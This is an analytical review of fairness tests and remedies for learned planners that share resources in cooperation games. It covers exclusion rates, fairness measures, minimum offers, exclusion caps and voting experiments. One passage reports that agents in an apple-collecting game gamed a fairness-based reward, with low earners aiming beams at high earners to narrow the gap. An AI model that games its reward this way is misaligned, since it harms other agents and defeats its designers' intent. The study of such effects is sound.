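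Random games may miss the situations where a rule does the most harm. Wang and Xie's program searches for them by taking games with unequal outcomes, changing the agents' positions and speeds partway through, and replaying the rest. In one environment it found about 1,130 unfair games, against 84 for random testing. In the food-gathering game it recorded about 20,600 on a stated budget of 18,000 games, so it evidently checked more games than the budget counts, and its lead over random testing there may be inflated. A tester of the flower-field planner could vary needs, earlier returns and the other players' behaviour in the same way. The results would show how badly the rule can go wrong but not how often, because the search looks for bad cases.

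Finally, the tester repeats the comparison with people, drawing lots to decide who has the high need. In each round, the game takes coins equal to their need before any can count towards a bonus. The tester draws lots because people who are poor outside the experiment may also play differently.

This step needs more people than the flower-field experiments had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in exclusion from 10% to 20%, a tester must include about 200 people with high needs and 200 with low needs. If 40 groups each contained one matched pair, there would be only 40 of each, and exclusion would have to rise from 10% to about 35% for the tester to have the same chance of detecting it.

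### A player who can return only 60%

Hand-made rules are good for trying the test because anyone can work out what they do. Suppose three players return 71.4% of every offer, the rate that keeps the flower field going, while a fourth must keep 40% and always returns the other 60%, its full capacity.

Under the proportional rule, each player's next offer is 1.4 times what they returned, as long as the pool is below its maximum. For the first three players, 1.4 × 0.714 = 1, so their offers stay at 50. For the fourth, 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so their offer shrinks by 16% a round. Under the equal rule, everyone's offer shrinks by 4% a round.

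| Round | Pool, proportional rule | Fourth player's offer | Each other player's offer | Pool, equal rule | Everyone's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 174.9 | 24.9 | 50 | 169.9 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 160.4 | 10.4 | 50 | 138.5 | 34.6 |
| 20 | 151.8 | 1.8 | 50 | 92.1 | 23.0 |
| 24 | 150.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 78.2 | 19.6 |
| 40 | 150 | 0 | 50 | 40.7 | 10.2 |

The proportional rule permanently excludes the fourth player from round 24, an exclusion rate of 17 in 40 rounds. The only player excluded is the only one who gave full capacity, so the false-exclusion rate is 100%. The exclusion would happen sooner in the real game because players can return only whole flowers. A player who must keep at least 40% would return 30, 25, 21, 17 and so on, and would be excluded from round 15, after returning 149 of the 259 flowers they had received.

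More generosity from the others would not help the fourth player. If they returned 75.2%, enough to keep the pool full despite the fourth player's shortfall, that player's share would shrink faster and the exclusion would begin in round 20 instead of round 24.

The equal rule excludes nobody in 40 rounds, but the field is shrinking. If the game went on, all four offers would drop below one flower in round 97. With the extra generosity, the three others would return 75.2% and each keep 12.4 flowers a round instead of 14.3, but the field would last indefinitely with everyone included.

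A fixed need is much harder to meet than one that shrinks with the offer. If the fourth player needs 20 flowers every round, the proportional rule offers 50, 42, 30.8 and 15.1. The last offer doesn't cover the need, so the player returns nothing and is excluded from round 5 onward. Under the equal rule, the offers cover the need for ten rounds instead of three, but the pool is nearly empty by round 22. Testers should try both kinds of need, because some real needs, such as rent, stay fixed when income falls.

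### A network where the poor cannot cooperate

Oin and colleagues designed their simulated network so that players with too few units cannot cooperate. A player with *d* neighbours belongs to *d* + 1 pools, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour, and needs at least *d* + 1 units to cooperate. The average player has four neighbours and so needs five units. Cooperators contribute this minimum plus half of anything above it, and contributions grow by 50%. Every player also loses *d* units a round to upkeep, plus 5% of any holdings above *d*.

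All players start with 20 units, and a random half of them start as defectors. Under proportional sharing, a defector receives nothing and still pays upkeep. Over four rounds, the holdings of a defector with four neighbours fall from 20 to 15.2, 10.6, 6.3 and then 2.2, which is below the minimum needed to cooperate. Players change their behaviour only by copying a neighbour, so a defector who does not copy a cooperator in those few rounds cannot cooperate for the rest of the simulation because of the random starting arrangement.

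| Rule | Share of players cooperating | Gini coefficient of holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | nearly 0 | near 0 on most networks, because everyone is poor |
| Proportional | about 0.5 | about 0.65 |
| Learned planner | nearly 1 | about 0.3 |

The comparison favors the planner more than it appears to. The planner's figures come from runs of 200 steps on networks where a few players have most of the connections, whereas the default length for the hand-made rules was 20,000 steps. The low coefficient is also not guaranteed, as Oin and colleagues acknowledge, because the planner was rewarded only for average holdings.

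Players also need more than the official minimum of 5 units to avoid getting poorer. Suppose that everyone has four neighbours, holds 10 units and cooperates. Each player contributes 7.5 units and gains 3.75 from growth but pays 4.3 in upkeep, so the whole group gets poorer. If each player holds 15 units, the gain is 5 and upkeep is 4.55, so the group gets richer. The break-even point is 12.75 units, more than twice the official minimum. A tester who defines capacity by a rule's formal entry requirement could therefore miss people who meet it but are still getting poorer.

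Oin and colleagues distilled the planner into two simpler rules. The first, M1, is the mixture described earlier, which depends only on a group's average savings. It worked well where everyone had the same number of neighbours and poorly elsewhere. The second, M2, also takes into account how many neighbours the player at the centre of the pool has. These are its weights for the poorest groups:

| Neighbours of the central player | Proportional | Equal | Paid to the central player |
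|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 4 to 6 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 7 to 19 | 87% | 13% | under 1% |

M2 gives the most protection to players on the edge of the network. A locked-out player with two neighbours gets about 17% of the pool centred on them, compared with nothing under proportional sharing. What players with three to six neighbours receive depends almost entirely on what they contribute. M2 shares more equally around the best-connected players, which stops wealth from concentrating at the centre of the network. In one of the richer bands, the equally shared part reaches 32%.

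Players with two neighbours receive their largest payment, 47% of the pool, in the second-poorest band, where average holdings are about 163 units and cooperation requires only 3. This fits poorly with the explanation that M2 keeps such players out of a poverty trap, although that average could include a central player with almost nothing and two rich neighbours. A rule based on the central player's own holdings would avoid this ambiguity.

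M2 kept cooperation high over 20,000 steps on new networks of all four types, including the two types on which the planner's performance declined. It also remained effective when Oin and colleagues changed the growth rate, the size of the pools, the number of players and the randomness of players' decisions.

Where connections were most unequal, M2's Gini coefficient was 0.28. The team got the same figure when it forced everyone to cooperate and divided every pool equally, so almost all the remaining inequality came from the network itself. Whether that inequality is unfair depends on what each player needs. In the ideal case, the team's formula gives a player with two neighbours about 267 units and a player with 19 neighbours about 1,767. But the first needs 3 units to cooperate and the second needs 20, so they are nearly equal relative to need, each holding between 88 and 89 times the minimum.

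All the players were simulated, and real people might not copy whichever neighbour is earning more. The simulation also never included a player who was willing to contribute throughout but unable to, which is the most important case for a fairness test.

### What a clean result can hide

A planner can discriminate even if it doesn't know who anyone is. The flower-field planner ignores identity, so two players with the same record always receive the same offer. This property, called permutation equivariance, rules out favouritism towards whoever happens to be player 1. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes earlier work that used it to reduce unfairness among agents that had fallen into different roles.

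A planner that judges players only by their records can't account for unequal abilities. Suppose that two players are each offered 50 flowers and return 30. One had to keep 20 and gave everything they could, while the other had no needs and gave 60% of capacity. Their records are identical, so the planner must treat them identically. It either punishes someone who did nothing wrong or fails to punish the one who held back. Further training can't solve this, because the planner's inputs don't include the players' needs. Players with equal goodwill but unequal needs usually have different records, so the planner can treat the needier one worse.

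Simulated players can also mislead. The virtual players in the flower-field study imitate people who had no needs to meet, so when one of those people returned nothing from a usable offer, it was by choice. A tester can cap a virtual player's returns to imitate low capacity, but the underlying network still behaves like someone who could have given more. It has no input for need, so it can't become cautious after a bad round or give up when offers no longer meet its needs. The other three virtual players learned to respond to low returns from people who were holding back, whereas real players who knew about a group member's need might be more forgiving.

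For the same reason, nobody can run this test on the existing human data. Koster and colleagues did not collect a full record of age, income and health, but even that would not be enough. Any player offered at least one flower could return the whole offer, except for any fraction of a flower, so the data contain no players with unequal needs to compare.

The cut-off between fair and unfair can also let a bad rule pass. Wang and Xie set theirs by running the trained agents at random and choosing a level that was clearly unfair "yet not overly frequent". That was sensible for their purpose of comparing search methods. In an audit, though, the more often a rule was unfair, the more unfairness the auditor would accept as normal. An auditor should fix the acceptable false-exclusion rate before running the rule.

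### Where fairness measures disagree

The player who can return only 60% is also useful for testing the measures themselves. Over 40 rounds, the proportional rule leaves this player with 124 coins and the other three with 571 each, while the equal rule leaves this player with 402 and the other three with 287 each.

| Measure | Proportional rule | Equal rule | Better rule by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
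| Total surplus | 1,838 | 1,264 | Proportional |
| Geometric mean | 390 | 313 | Proportional |
| Worst-off player's surplus | 124 | 287 | Equal |
| Gini coefficient | 0.18 | 0.07 | Equal |
| Jain's index | 0.85 | 0.98 | Equal |
| False-exclusion rate | 100% | 0% | Equal |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four surpluses. It ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, a criterion called proportional fairness. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) proposed proportional fairness as a fairer goal for agents than the total in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. Here the geometric mean, like the total, is higher under the proportional rule, which permanently excludes a player. The result depends on which rounds are counted. If only the rounds from 25 onwards are counted, the equal rule scores higher, because the fourth player earns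 nothing in those rounds under the proportional rule and the geometric mean is therefore zero.

Other criteria can score either rule higher, depending on the weights chosen. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one family, generalised Gini welfare functions, which rank players from poorest to richest and give the poorer ones more weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the proportional rule scores 392 and the equal rule 299. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the proportional rule scores 258 and the equal rule still scores 299.

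The alpha-fair objective changes sides at an α of about 1.9, well above the level at which training became unstable for Xu and colleagues.

Jain's index is higher for the equal rule, but the proportional rule still scores 0.85, which is above the 0.80 threshold that Wang and Xie used in two of their environments. One person's exclusion lowers the index less in a larger group. If one person out of 50 gets nothing and the rest share equally, the index is 0.98. A rule could shut out nine of the 50 and still score above 0.80.

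All the measures in the table except the false-exclusion rate have a more basic flaw, which is that they count coins spent on needs as surplus. Under the equal rule, the fourth player's 402 coins make them look like the richest member of the group, although they spent all of them on needs. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes the Pigou–Dalton principle, a widely accepted condition that a fairness score should improve when resources move from someone better off to someone worse off. Applied to these raw surpluses, the principle would favour taking coins from the fourth player, who was the only one with none to spare.

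*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of mistake can damage cooperation as well as measurement. In its example, one of two prisoners gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner betrays the other, the betrayer serves five years and the victim three, so comparing their sentences makes the betrayer look like the wronged one.

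The team then trained ten agents in an apple-collecting game where five earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. One established method penalises agents for earning less than others. Under this penalty, the low earners stopped moving, because they could not catch up however well they behaved. Under another method, which rewards agents for matching the group's earnings, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, since removing them narrowed the gap.

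The remedy was to score each agent within its own range:

(current reward − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

The reward here is a running total in which older rewards fade. Demir and colleagues also weighted each agent's concern for fairness separately, so that agents with more influence over the environment could be held to a higher standard. They replaced global information with estimates that agents passed on when they met. With all three changes, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners, and both types cooperated more.

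An auditor should change the formula before using it, because it bases each agent's range on what that agent has actually received. Suppose a planner has never offered one player more than 2 flowers and now offers 2, while another player has received up to 50 and now gets 40. If the lowest offer to each was 0, the first scores 1 and the second 0.8, so the player the rule has nearly shut out appears to be treated better. The auditor should instead base the top of the range on what the pool could have provided and the bottom on what the player needs.

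## Making a rule less harsh without losing cooperation

If a rule fails such a test, its designer can change when it punishes players, how long the punishment lasts, or what punished players still receive. The best-tested change of this kind is a formula that Koster and colleagues wrote after studying their flower-field planner.

### A rule that shares more as the pool fills

Like the hand-made rules, the formula mixes equal and proportional offers. The difference is that the weight on equal sharing now depends on the size of the pool:

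*w* = (pool / 200)^22.

With an exponent this large, the rule is fully equal when the pool is full and almost entirely proportional once the pool has dropped by a fifth. If one player returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts, the offers are:

| Pool | *w* | Player who returned nothing | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
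| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| 160 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 53.2 |

When the pool is below about 169, the first player's offer is less than one flower, which counts as exclusion. Under this rule, the exclusion ends as soon as the others have refilled the pool, whereas it would be permanent under the proportional rule.

The team tried 101 exponents, from less than 0.01 to almost 150, and kept the one that gave virtual players the highest surplus. Lower exponents did worse because they start sharing earlier, when re-included players receive too little to take part properly. With an exponent of 1, for example, a player who returned nothing gets 2 flowers from a pool of 40. Early sharing can also stop the pool from recovering. If the pool is at 100, an exponent of 1 gives that player 12.5 flowers. If the player keeps them and the others return 75% of their offers, the pool falls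 to 92, whereas with an exponent of 22 it grows to 105.

The formula contains no fixed sentence, so the length of an exclusion depends on how generous the other players are. Suppose one player keeps a whole offer of 50 flowers from a full pool. Ignoring the rule that players return only whole flowers, this is what happens next:

| Share of offers the other three return | Pool after the offence | Length of exclusion | Next usable offer |
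|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | 150 | Permanent | None |
| 75% | 157.5 | 2 rounds | 1.7 |
| 80% | 168 | 1 round | 10.8 |
| 85% | 178.5 | None | 3.7 |

If the others return exactly the sustainable 71.4%, the pool stays at 150 and the offender never gets back in, so the simplified rule is as harsh as the proportional one.

The same is true for the player from the fairness test who can return only 60% of each offer. If the other three return 71.4%, the simplified rule permanently excludes this player starting in round 26, only two rounds later than the proportional rule does. But if the others return 75.2%, the pool stays full and all four players keep receiving 50 flowers. The simplified rule at least lets willing members make up for one who can return less, whereas under the proportional rule their higher returns made the exclusion come sooner.

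### How the simplified rule did with people

Experiment 2 tested the proportional rule, the simplified rule and the original planner with 40 groups each. The simplified rule and the planner both produced more surplus and kept more players active than the proportional rule. Surplus did not differ detectably between the simplified rule and the planner, although 40 groups each would not reveal a small difference. The Gini coefficient was lower under the simplified rule than under either of the others.

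Experiment 3 compared the simplified rule with the retrained planner, using 80 groups for each. This time, groups under the planner earned more, but their earnings were less equal. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen planner group would out-earn a randomly chosen simplified-rule group about 61% of the time, and that the simplified-rule group would have more equal earnings about 76% of the time. A designer who picks the simplified rule therefore gives up a little surplus for a clearer gain in equality.

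After both experiments, players rated eight statements about the manager of the field on a five-point scale. They found the simplified rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions than the planner, and they were more willing to play under it again. But the instructions explained how the simplified rule worked, while Koster and colleagues deliberately told players under the planner only its goal. Because the ratings compare an explained rule with an unexplained one, they don't show how much of the preference was for the offers themselves. A fairer comparison would describe both rules in equal detail, or give only the goal of each.

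The surplus figures have the same weakness in principle. But simulations with virtual players, which were given no instructions, accurately predicted the results under the simplified rule, even though none of the players' training data came from that rule. This suggests that the rule works mainly through its offers.

In Experiment 4, surplus grew over three consecutive games under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. The chance that a planner group would out-earn a proportional group, calculated as before, was about 64% in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Forgiveness remained effective as players gained experience. But Experiment 4 did not include the simplified rule, which is more predictable than the planner and so easier to exploit.

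### Placing free riders among cooperators

A planner can also be milder by changing whom people deal with. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that recommends links between people. Sixteen players in a network play 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs the player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. The planner sees the network and everyone's last choice, then suggests links to add or remove. Players can refuse its suggestions.

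The team trained the planner on simulated players whose behaviour followed simple equations fitted to data from the human comparison groups. Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had and how many of them cooperated. The team then tested the planner on new people and compared it with three alternatives. Cooperation began at an average of 69.5% across all groups.

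| What the planner did | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Recommended changes to a random 30% of possible links | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separated defectors from cooperators, then linked cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner almost always recommended making links between cooperators and cutting links between defectors. It also recommended linking defectors to cooperators, an average of 1.4 times per defector in each of the first four rounds and 0.9 times in each of the last four. As the game went on, it recommended cutting more of these mixed links. Cooperators ended up at the centre of the network with many neighbours, and defectors ended up at the edge with a few, nearly all of them cooperators.

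A defector with ten cooperating neighbours earns 1.00 a round, and switching to cooperation would cost it 0.50 a round. With three cooperating neighbours, it earns 0.30 and switching would cost 0.15. A small, friendly neighbourhood therefore limits both what a defector can take and what it loses by starting to cooperate. Cooperation is still not the more profitable choice. Defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators, and McKee and colleagues suggest that people probably cooperated anyway because they wanted to be fair or to conform.

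To check their understanding of the planner, the team wrote a simple rule that uses only the players' last choices and the round number. It recommends cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner had. The team also tested two other rules. One copied the planner's number of links but ignored how people had behaved, and the other linked people as densely as possible. Cooperation fell under both, and more steeply under the second, which showed that having more links was not what had raised cooperation.

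Separation may compare better than the table suggests. McKee and colleagues based their separating planner on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which bots with only local knowledge changed the links between people and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Some versions of separation can evidently do better than 61.2%, so it is safer to conclude that separation is unnecessary than that it fails.

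This approach also depends on having many possible partners. In the flower field, all four players draw on one pool, so the planner can limit a free rider's damage only by offering less.

### A guaranteed minimum

A minimum offer would let every player keep taking part, whatever they returned last time. The mixed rule in Experiment 1 already gives each player at least an eighth of the pool, but only 30% of its fields lasted. Nobody appears to have tested a smaller minimum, or added any minimum to a learned rule.

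A minimum offer has to be large enough for a player to recover from it. The proportional rule offers 1.4 times the player's last return while the pool is below its maximum, and players can return only whole flowers. Someone who receives 1 flower and returns it is offered 1.4, can again return only 1, and stays there. A player who starts with 2 is stuck at 2.8. One who starts with 3 and returns every whole flower is offered 4.2, then 5.6, then 7, and reaches 42 after nine rounds. The lowest minimum that would let a willing player recover is therefore 3 flowers, and the player would have to keep almost nothing along the way.

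The other players lose little. If one player keeps a minimum of 5 flowers every round and returns nothing, the other three must return 73.3% of their offers to keep the pool full. They can then keep 17.4 flowers each, compared with 19 if the planner excluded that player completely.

Cartwright, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution, Growth, and Inequality*, tested something similar to a minimum with 648 people. They played in groups of four, and each player's earnings from one round became their endowment for the next, so early losses carried forward. Some groups paid a 50% tax on everything they held at the end of a round, and the game split the proceeds equally among the four players. This guaranteed each player an eighth of the group's wealth, the same fraction that the mixed rule guarantees from the pool. The tax reduced inequality and did not necessarily reduce growth. When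 players began with unequal endowments, taxed groups could end up at least as wealthy as untaxed ones. In versions where players voted on the tax rate, support for higher taxes grew over time.

The same fraction did much better here than in the flower field, partly because these groups had no stock to destroy. A group that contributed nothing stopped growing but could start again. The tax also made free riding less tempting. Without it, a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.375, a loss of 0.625. With it, a player who keeps the unit ends up with only 0.625, while contributing it still returns 0.375, so the loss from contributing shrinks to 0.25. A minimum offer on its own doesn't have this effect, so the experiment is better evidence for taxing what people keep than for an unconditional minimum.

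Timing may also matter. In *Old habits die hard*, Ramalingam and Stoddard (2020) had groups of two richer and two poorer players play a public goods game, then gave the poorer players more money. In some groups the money came from the richer players, and in others it was new. Neither kind of transfer raised cooperation above the level in groups that had always been equal. Formerly poor players copied the low contributions of the rich. The poorer players could always contribute something, so the experiment is weak evidence about rescuing people from a poverty trap. The result is still a reason to build a minimum into a rule from the start instead of adding it after the group has split.

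### Caps on exclusion, notice and appeal

Capping the length of an exclusion is the remedy with the most direct evidence from people. In the first round of the experiment by Solda and Villeval, before anyone had been punished, members withdrew an average of 12.2 units when exclusion was impossible, 7.7 when it would last one round and 6.8 when it would last three. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, so the possibility of exclusion reduced withdrawals at first, but a longer exclusion had no clear further effect. Over the whole game, however, longer exclusions held withdrawals down better.

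People also cut their withdrawals after short exclusions, by about 5 units after one round out and about 6 after three, compared with members who had stayed in. Part of this drop would probably have happened anyway, because groups exclude people who have just withdrawn more than they usually do.

A cap on exclusion in the flower field should not be shorter than the break-even length of about three rounds, or keeping a whole offer becomes profitable. The planner also needs to limit its first offer to a returning player. If the pool holds 150 flowers and the player keeps an entire equal share of 37.5, the pool falls to 112.5, assuming the others return the sustainable share. If this happens again, it falls to 84.4. A trial offer of 10 flowers would risk far less, and the planner could raise it if the player returned a good share.

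Researchers have tested advance notice only indirectly. Experiments 2 and 3 gave a general explanation of the simplified rule: everyone gets flowers when there are many, and the players who returned most get more when there are few. The explanation left out that "many" means a pool more than 84% full and that a low return could lead to an offer of nothing usable. Nobody has compared the same learned rule with and without a specific warning. The nearest evidence is Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, in which votes that fell short of expulsion worked as warnings. In Rehm's fishery, requiring a warning and evidence made language models less willing to remove someone, but that ballot did not test whether cooperation would survive.

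Appeal appears to be untested in all of these games. It would be most useful for facts the planner cannot observe, such as an illness or a failed harvest. If a player who kept 50 flowers automatically gets another full offer while the appeal is pending, a dishonest player can gain a further 35.7 coins over the sustainable share. If the player gets nothing, an innocent player serves the exclusion before the appeal is heard. A small interim offer would limit both harms.

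### Reserve funds

In Rehm's fishery, a stocked treasury kept together groups that would otherwise have starved or exiled members, but that reserve came from outside the game. A group that has to build its own reserve gives up some of its surplus. In the flower field, flowers the planner holds back do not grow, so keeping 20 of the 200 in reserve lowers the sustainable surplus by 10%, from 57.1 to 51.4 coins a round. When Koster and colleagues collected their first data, they tried rules that left up to 40% of the pool unallocated, but the best-performing rules always allocated the whole pool.

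That result came from a game without bad harvests, so a reserve had nothing to insure against. In a real fishery or savings club, a reserve might be worth a 10% loss. A fund that pays only members who have proved a shortage would also cost less than guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

### Letting members vote on the shares

Members could also decide how harsh to be. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 76 groups of five over 25 rounds. Each player received 10 units a round, and the game doubled whatever they put into a shared fund. In most groups, players voted each round on who should share the fund: those who had given at least the group average, those who had given no more than the average, or everyone. They could also abstain. The other groups had no vote and always shared the fund equally.

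| | No vote | Free vote | Vote costs 1 unit | Vote costs 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 3.88 | 6.99 | 6.44 | 5.12 |
| Abstentions | – | 2.4% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Average payout, minus the cost of voting | 7.76 | 13.98 | 12.16 | 8.47 |

When voting was free, contributions rose over the rounds instead of falling. When voting had a cost, people stopped voting and left others to maintain the rule, but those who still voted were no more favourable to low contributors. At a cost of 3 units, abstainers received 1.84 units more per round than voters in the same group, and a round in which abstaining paid well led more players to abstain in the next. Contributions were still higher than without a vote, but the gain in payouts was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Players also remembered voting more often than they had, so a group might not notice that only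 a few members were maintaining its rule.

The experiment compared voted redistribution with equal shares, so it cannot separate the effect of voting from the effect of rewarding contributors. The rule that voters preferred is also harsh on low contributors. If five players give 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, the first three receive 20 each and the other two get nothing. Everyone gets 10 new units in the next round, so nobody falls into a poverty trap. But if some members could contribute less than others, the same rule could shut out the poorest member every round.

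The result also suggests that if contesting an exclusion takes money or effort, many people may not bother, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the rule is fair. Salahshour and colleagues gave players enough credit to pay for every vote, but an excluded player with no income would not have that credit.

### Whether mercy invites free riding

The usual objection to all these remedies is that people will exploit them. Under the simplified rule, a free rider gains more when the other players are more generous. If three players return 80% of their offers, a fourth who never returns anything will average about 20 flowers a round in the long run, more than the 14.3 that a player keeps by returning the sustainable share. If the others return only 75%, the free rider averages about 9. Free riding becomes the better strategy when the others return more than about 77%.

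Some experiments with people also support the objection. Solda and Villeval found that longer suspensions kept withdrawals lower. They also describe an experiment by Kopanyi-Peuker and colleagues (2017) in which a manager could replace members of a team. The fear of dismissal raised cooperation, but only while the threat remained. The equal rule, which penalizes nothing until the pool is empty, destroyed nearly all of its fields.

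The flower-field planner forgave quickly, and its groups did better with each game. McKee and colleagues' planner let defectors earn at least as much as cooperators, but cooperation still rose. Players under the simplified rule could have exploited others' generosity, yet their groups produced more surplus than groups under the much harsher proportional rule.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish mercy that depends on behaviour or the state of the resource from mercy that is unconditional. The successful planners reduced what free riders could take, then gave them a way to regain access. Rules that ignored behaviour, including McKee and colleagues' two rules for adding links, lost cooperation. The evidence therefore favours short, conditional exclusion over both permanent exclusion and unconditional sharing, at least in games of 15 to 40 rounds. It is weakest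 for the simplified rule, because players in Experiments 2 and 3 had only one game to discover that almost any behaviour goes unpunished when the pool is full. Testing that rule over three consecutive games, as Experiment 4 did for the planner, would show whether people learn to exploit it.
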